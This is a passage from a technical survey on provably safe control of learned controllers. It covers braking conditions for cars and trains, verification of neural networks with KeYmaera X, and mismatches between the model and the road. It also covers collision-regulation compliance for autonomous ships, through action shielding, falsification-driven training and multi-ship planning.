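The braking condition is easy to derive by hand, but conditions for other systems are harder. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that derives them automatically. An engineer supplies the possible actions, the equations of motion and the safety requirement, and leaves the conditions blank.

One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. The program first finds the invariant, which is the set of all states in which braking from now on would keep the train safe. It then permits an action only if taking it for up to T seconds is certain to preserve the invariant. For acceleration, this gives the same condition as above, but with ">" instead of "≥". Braking needs no precondition.

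The train's conditions are also optimal, meaning that they exclude only states from which the train could not stay safe and forbid only actions that would not keep it safe. If braking immediately would not stop the train in time, no other action would.

Some systems need more than a single fallback action. One example is a robot that can only move left or down, at a constant speed, through a corridor with a corner. In the vertical part, it can keep moving down forever, but in the horizontal part, it has to move left and then turn down at the corner. The program therefore also checks fallback plans that switch between actions. It finds that the horizontal part is safe only if the corridor is wider than the distance the robot travels between decisions, since otherwise the robot could miss the turn.

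The program solved eight such problems in 14 to 49 seconds each. The theorem prover KeYmaera X, which checks proofs about systems that combine computer control with continuous motion, confirmed all eight solutions. The researchers tested for optimality manually and found that six were optimal. The method is limited to fairly small problems because one of its steps takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

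In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) object that safety conditions fixed before training can restrict a learner unnecessarily. Their method, REVEL, updates the fallback controller and its invariant as the policy improves. It lets the neural network act only if every possible next state satisfies the invariant. They report that the resulting policies outperformed those trained with a fixed shield.

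### Checking a neural network against the conditions

An engineer can also check a trained network against the conditions, so that it can drive without a shield. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, check the implication

invariant → the network selects a permitted action

This check covers only one step at a time, but the separate proof about the car's motion shows that every permitted action preserves the invariant. Together, the two proofs guarantee safety for unlimited time. The network has to pass the check only in states that satisfy the invariant, because a car that starts in such a state never reaches one that violates it.

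The conditions contain squares such as v², but most tools for checking networks accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate these terms with straight segments and then test each reported violation against the exact condition. For cruise control, their tool took 47 to 300 seconds to prove a network safe or list all its counterexamples.

They also checked eight networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, each used after a different previous piece of advice. The tool proved two networks safe and found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with counterexamples in each of the others. In one counterexample, the previous advice was to climb, and the network then advised a descent that brought the two aircraft dangerously close six seconds later. The two proofs assume that the other aircraft is in level flight. A less thorough search without this assumption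 found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, extended the braking condition to a car that follows another on a single-lane highway. The car in front may brake at any time, but it also travels some distance before it stops. If its speed is w and its strongest braking is C, the rule for accelerating becomes

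gap + w²/(2C) > v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT)

Here the gap is the distance between the bumpers, and B is the following car's guaranteed minimum braking. Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s and the car in front brakes at C = 8 m/s². The car in front needs 6.25 m to stop, and the following car needs 17.35 m if it accelerates first. The following car may therefore accelerate if the gap is more than 17.35 − 6.25 = 11.1 m.

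Prebet and colleagues trained a network in the simulator highway-env and checked it against these conditions. The solver found 14,917 regions with counterexamples. The researchers started simulations from one state in each region and saw 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. They saw 3,593 crashes when the car in front made an emergency stop.

The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations in which the car in front braked hard, each starting from a random state that left enough room to stop. The network crashed in 996 of them. It never crashed when a monitor replaced forbidden actions with braking, or when a shield chose the permitted action that the network ranked highest. The researchers suggest that the network had not learned to brake in time because cars in the simulator rarely made emergency stops.

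They then trained a smaller network in traffic with frequent emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 random tests, but the solver still found 11,059 regions with counterexamples. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. More realistic training improved the network's average behaviour without making it safe in every state.

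Counterexamples can also guide a repair. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* describes a method that repaired five cruise controllers, each following a car moving at constant speed. The method changed their actions mainly near the braking boundary, which separates states where the car can still stop in time from states where it cannot. It then proved all five safe for unlimited time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. In a smaller version of the task, repair and verification took 163 seconds on average without information about the boundary, 29 seconds when the method recorded, as it ran, the states where the car could no longer stop in time, and 3 seconds when it was given the exact boundary at the start.

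### When the road differs from the model

All these proofs depend on assumptions about the brakes, the reaction time and other vehicles. The table shows how the gap required to accelerate towards the stationary obstacle at 10 m/s changes with the first two:

| Braking rate | Reaction time | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 17.35 m |
| 3 m/s² | 0.5 s | 25.42 m |
| 5 m/s² | 1 s | 25.40 m |
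| 3 m/s² | 1 s | 35.00 m |

If the rule assumes a braking rate of 5 m/s² but a wet road reduces it to 3 m/s², the rule still allows the car to accelerate when it is 17.35 m from the obstacle. If the car accelerates and then brakes at the next decision, it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The proof is still valid, but only for a car that can brake at 5 m/s².

An engineer can allow for this by using the weakest braking and the longest reaction time that could occur. The car then keeps a much larger gap than it needs on a dry road. Assumptions about other vehicles require similar caution. In the highway example, if the engineer assumes that the car in front brakes at no more than 5 m/s² when it can brake at 8 m/s², the calculated gap is 7.35 m instead of the 11.1 m needed.

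Larger margins do not protect against every unexpected event. A car travelling at 10 m/s that needs 10 m to stop has no safe action left if another vehicle pulls in 8 m ahead and stops instantly. The highway proof excludes this case by assuming a single lane.

The simulator that Prebet and colleagues used also differed from the written specification of the driving task. Its "brake" action originally lowered a target speed by 5 m/s instead of applying the brakes, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. The proof relies on braking as the fallback, so it did not apply to controllers that used this action, and the researchers had to train new ones with direct control of acceleration.

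A smaller mismatch arose because the simulator calculated the car's motion in steps that were too coarse. In 221 of the simulations with the second network, the car would have crashed even with maximum braking, which the proof rules out. These crashes disappeared with finer steps.

In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch recommends monitoring whether the environment behaves as the proof assumes. In the example with the stationary obstacle, half a second of braking should reduce the speed by 2.5 m/s. If the speed falls by only 1.5 m/s, the monitor can detect that the brakes are weaker than expected. But a car that began braking with no margin can no longer stop in time. Mitsch also suggests comparing the car's safety margins on the road with those in training, which could reveal a difference before an emergency.

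Justified Speculative Control switches off the protection whenever its monitor detects that the model has failed. In the highway study, the simulator differed from the model so often that a strict monitor used this way would have disabled the shield in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. This kept the shield on, but the check could no longer detect when the brakes or the other car behaved differently from the model.

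## Ships at sea: rules that require a manoeuvre

A car can satisfy its stopping rule by braking, but the traffic rules for ships often require a turn, which takes time and must be large enough for the other crew to notice. When two motor vessels are on a collision course, the international collision regulations (COLREGS) usually make one of them the give-way vessel, which must change course early and clearly. The other, the stand-on vessel, must keep its course and speed. If the ships meet head-on, both must give way.

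In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) trained a controller for a simulated container ship and let it choose only actions that comply with these rules.

### A duty with a deadline

If another ship is crossing from the right, the controller's own ship has to give way by turning right. With the study's numbers, the rule is

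□(crossing → (◇[0, 130 s](turned right by at least 20°) ∧ ◇[60 s, 200 s](no collision course)))

The brackets after ◇ give the period in which the event must happen. "Crossing" means an encounter is beginning and will last at least 60 seconds if both ships keep their course and speed.

This obligation covers a period rather than a single decision, so a ship that has held its course for 100 seconds has not yet broken the rule. At the fastest turning rate the controller normally uses, 0.018 radians per second, a 20° turn takes about 19 seconds, so the ship must start turning by about 110 seconds into the encounter. A step-wise check of the current state and action cannot detect that this time has passed unless the state includes the time since the encounter began. The rule is still a safety requirement because it has a deadline.

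Under the rule for stand-on vessels, the vessel must not turn by 10° or more until its duty ends. The printed formula omits speed, which the regulations also require the vessel to maintain. A stand-on vessel that slowed down would therefore satisfy the formula.

### Recognising the encounter

The program first tests for a collision course. It assumes that both ships keep their course and speed, and checks whether they would pass within about two ship lengths of each other in the next 420 seconds. It then uses the other ship's position and heading to identify the encounter:

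| Other ship's position | Other ship's heading | Duty of the controller's ship |
|---|---|---|
| 5° to 112.5° to the right | towards the left | turn right |
| 5° to 112.5° to the left | towards the right | keep course and speed |
| within 5° of straight ahead | within 5° of the opposite direction | turn right |
| ahead, and slower | similar direction | overtake on either side, with a clear turn |
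| behind, and faster | similar direction | keep course and speed |

Krasowski and Althoff prove that two ships can never be in more than one of these encounters at once, so the rules for them cannot conflict. Their proof that the controller follows the rules also requires every collision course to fit one of the encounters, but under the printed definitions some do not. Suppose two ships approach at equal speed on courses 8° away from exactly opposite. Each lies 4° to one side of the other's heading, which is too close to straight ahead for a crossing, but their headings are too far from opposite for a head-on encounter. Neither ship is required to turn until the emergency rule applies. Widening the head-on definition would close this gap.

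### From 49 actions to a few

Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, checks actions while the vehicle is moving because proving a policy safe in advance would mean covering every possible traffic situation, and each further round of training would require a new proof. The ship's controller therefore uses pre-shielding, which gives it a new list of permitted actions at each decision.

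Seven accelerations combined with seven turning rates make 49 normal actions. The paper counts the emergency action among the 49, but by this calculation it is the fiftieth. The paper also lists the smallest turning rate as 0.06 radians per second, which is twice the ship's maximum and probably a misprint for 0.006.

| Situation | Actions the policy may choose |
|---|---|
| No encounter | all 49 |
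| Stand-on vessel | 1: keep course and speed |
| Give-way vessel | at most 14 |
| Emergency | only the emergency action |

The limit is 14 because the ship must turn at least 20° in the first 40 seconds. Only two of the three turning rates to the required side are fast enough, and each can be combined with any of the seven accelerations. The 40-second requirement is stricter than the formula, which allows 130 seconds.

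The program permits a turn only if the turn can begin a complete manoeuvre. It simulates the first 40 seconds and checks that the ships stay apart and are no longer on a collision course at the end. If they are still on a collision course, it tries adding 40-second segments, up to 200 seconds in total, in which the ship keeps turning, holds its speed or accelerates. The search thus converts a duty with a deadline into a list of permitted actions for the current step.

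### One crossing encounter

Suppose two ships, each 175 metres long, are both travelling at 6 m/s. The controller's ship is heading north, and the other is approaching from its right, heading west. Both are 2,560 metres from the point where their paths cross.

1. The ships are 427 seconds from a collision. This is beyond the limit of 420, so all 49 actions are available.
2. Ten seconds later, they are 417 seconds from a collision. The other ship is 45° to the right and heading left, so this is a crossing encounter and the controller's ship must give way.
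3. The program predicts that the encounter will last at least another 60 seconds if neither ship turns, so the duty applies.
4. The program tests the possible turns. At 0.012 radians per second, the ship turns 27.5° in 40 seconds. If it keeps its speed, the ships will then pass about 800 metres apart. At 0.018 radians per second, the distance is about 1,200 metres. Both turns are acceptable, and the policy may choose the gentler one because it makes a shorter detour.
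5. After 40 seconds, the ships are no longer on a collision course, and all 49 actions are available again. The ship can head back towards its goal, but if it turns back too soon and creates a new collision course, it has to give way again.

### When the other ship does not cooperate

The search for a manoeuvre assumes that the other ship keeps its course and speed, but the emergency rule does not. The program calculates everywhere the other ship could be during the next 180 seconds, given a top speed of 10 m/s and a maximum acceleration of 0.045 m/s². The emergency begins if the controller's ship would enter that area by keeping its own course and speed.

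The emergency rule has the highest priority, followed by the three give-way rules and then the stand-on rule. A stand-on ship therefore holds its course at first, but takes action if the other ship fails to give way. The three give-way rules have equal priority, but once one applies, the others cannot apply until the collision course ends, so the ship does not switch manoeuvres halfway through a turn.

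During an emergency, a hand-written controller takes over from the policy. It can turn and accelerate harder than the policy normally may, and it has three modes:

- Normally, it steers towards a point behind the other ship's stern.
- If the other ship is coming towards it from ahead, it first turns 90°, because steering for the stern could bring the ships head-on.
- If the other ship is almost directly behind and a short acceleration is certain to resolve the emergency, it accelerates.

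The regulations do not define a manoeuvre that minimises the risk of collision, so Krasowski and Althoff could not prove that these manoeuvres minimise it. Their emergency rule requires an "emergency manoeuvre", which they define as whatever this controller does, so a ship that collided while following the controller would still satisfy the rule. The proof therefore covers compliance with the rules, and the evidence that the ship avoids collisions comes from tests.

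An emergency should end when the other ship is behind, moving away and more than 350 metres from the controller's ship. The printed formula has "at most" where the text has "larger than", so a program that copied the formula would end the emergency only when the ships were within 350 metres of each other.

If neither ship in the crossing example turned, the emergency would begin roughly 280 seconds before the collision. The give-way formula lets the ship finish its turn as late as 287 seconds before the collision, only seconds before the emergency would begin. Krasowski and Althoff note that the program has to detect encounters early enough to prevent an emergency during a normal turn. They chose the numbers by hand and left to future work a proof that the ship can always satisfy the rules.

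### The cost of compliance

The researchers generated 2,000 dangerous encounters, using 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing. They trained ten policies with each of three methods. The first penalised collisions but did not reward following the traffic rules. The second added that reward. *Sim2Sea* (2026) reports that this is still the usual approach in work that combines ship control with navigation. The third used the same reward and also restricted the policy to permitted actions. The researchers then retested the policies from the first two methods with the restriction switched on.

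| Training | Restriction during the test | Reached the goal | Collided | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | no | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Reward for following rules | no | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Collision penalty | yes | 44.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Reward for following rules | yes | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Restricted actions | yes | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

The reward for following the rules reduced violations only slightly. Each 10-second step in which a stand-on ship breaks its duty counts as a violation, so a single long turn can add several.

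Policies trained with the restriction reached the goal 4.4 percentage points less often than those trained with the rule reward alone, and their average run took 647 seconds instead of 544. Switching the restriction on only after training lowered the rate of reaching the goal by about 43 percentage points in both groups. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that this took the ships into situations that had rarely come up in training. The emergency controller also acted in about 10 per cent of steps for these policies, compared with 6 per cent for those trained with the restriction.

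The researchers also tested the ten policies on 49 encounters from recorded traffic off the coast of the United States. Switching the restriction on after training reduced performance by only 2 to 5 percentage points. No restricted ship collided, but this is weak evidence, because the unrestricted ships collided in only two of 490 runs (0.41 per cent).

In the generated encounters, the other ship kept an almost constant course and speed, so they test what happens when it fails to give way but not when it suddenly turns the wrong way. The study also assumes that the controller knows the other ship's exact position and speed. *Staying on Spec* (2026), which also considers encounters between two ships, presents a monitor that checks compliance under uncertainty and uses data to predict where the other ship could go.

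### Putting numbers on legal words

The regulations leave words such as "early" to the judgement of sailors, but a program needs a number for each of them:

| Question | Krasowski and Althoff's answer |
|---|---|
| When does a collision course matter? | when the ships could collide within 420 s |
| How early must a ship give way? | within 130 s of the start of the encounter |
| How large is a clear turn? | at least 20° |
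| How close is too close? | less than two ship lengths |

The researchers can adjust these numbers if the regulations change, but a proof of compliance holds only for the numbers chosen. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025), a later study that Krasowski and Althoff co-wrote, gives each ship a protected zone with a radius of 900 metres. The zones must not overlap, so the ships have to stay 1,800 metres apart. The turn in the crossing example, which left 800 metres between the ships, would satisfy the 2024 rules but not these. A sailor or a court could disagree with both distances.

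### Compliance without an encounter

Müller and colleagues left the policies' actions unrestricted and used a program to find scenarios that would make a policy break a give-way rule. The program controlled the other ship, searching first for movements that led to an encounter and then for movements that led to a violation. The other ship had to obey its own traffic rules, so that any violation was the policy's fault. The researchers then trained the policies on these scenarios.

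The table compares ordinary training on random scenarios with the version that used a search method called CMA-ES. Both groups faced the same random test scenarios:

| Result | Ordinary training | Training on scenarios from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a violation | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| Runs in which the ship had to give way | 21.0% | 37.6% |
| Compliance in those runs | 78.3% | 90.0% |
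| Runs that reached the goal | 75.1% | 45.6% |

In most of the runs in the first row, the ship never had to give way and so satisfied the rule vacuously, which makes the two groups look almost equally good. When the ship did have to give way, the ordinary policies broke the rule more than twice as often as the policies trained on difficult scenarios from the search. On such scenarios, the ordinary policies' compliance fell to 35.9 per cent, compared with at least 71.7 per cent for the other group.

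A policy can also raise its overall compliance by avoiding encounters, which may be sensible but can take the ship away from its goal. The better-trained policies had more encounters, made larger turns and reached the goal much less often. They still broke the rule in about a tenth of the runs in which it applied. Müller and colleagues recommend adding a safeguard like the one from 2024, which would first have to work with continuous steering and acceleration as well as a fixed list of actions.

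### Duties to several ships at once

Both studies cover only two ships, because the regulations assign duties between pairs of ships and do not specify what to do if these duties conflict. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*. Your ship must keep its course because one ship is overtaking it, but must also turn right because another is crossing from the right. The problem is becoming more pressing, because an international safety code from 2026 requires autonomous ships to follow the collision regulations.

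The 2024 priorities would put giving way above standing on, but Krasowski and Althoff adopted that order only for changes in an encounter with a single ship. They chose not to extend their proof to several ships without clearer regulations.

Lercher and colleagues plan routes without reinforcement learning, using a method that can leave some duties unranked. It measures how badly each possible route violates each duty. A route may do worse on one duty only if it does better on a more important one. Avoiding collisions comes first, as the regulations require. If holding course would cause a collision with the crossing ship and turning would not, the ship should turn, even though turning breaks its duty to the overtaking ship. If neither route causes a collision and the law does not rank the two duties, the method accepts either.

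Each ship's best route also depends on the others' routes, so the method looks for a combination in which no ship could comply better by changing only its own route. The researchers tested it on seven encounters with two to four ships. For every remaining violation, they could show either that a conflicting duty of higher or unranked priority forced it, or that no available route would have satisfied the rule.

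The ships have to exchange proposed routes and follow the same procedure, which a ship with a human crew may not do. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of ships. A faster version, in which the ships take turns improving their routes, usually settled within about three rounds, but it sometimes needed up to 20 starting points to find the best solution.
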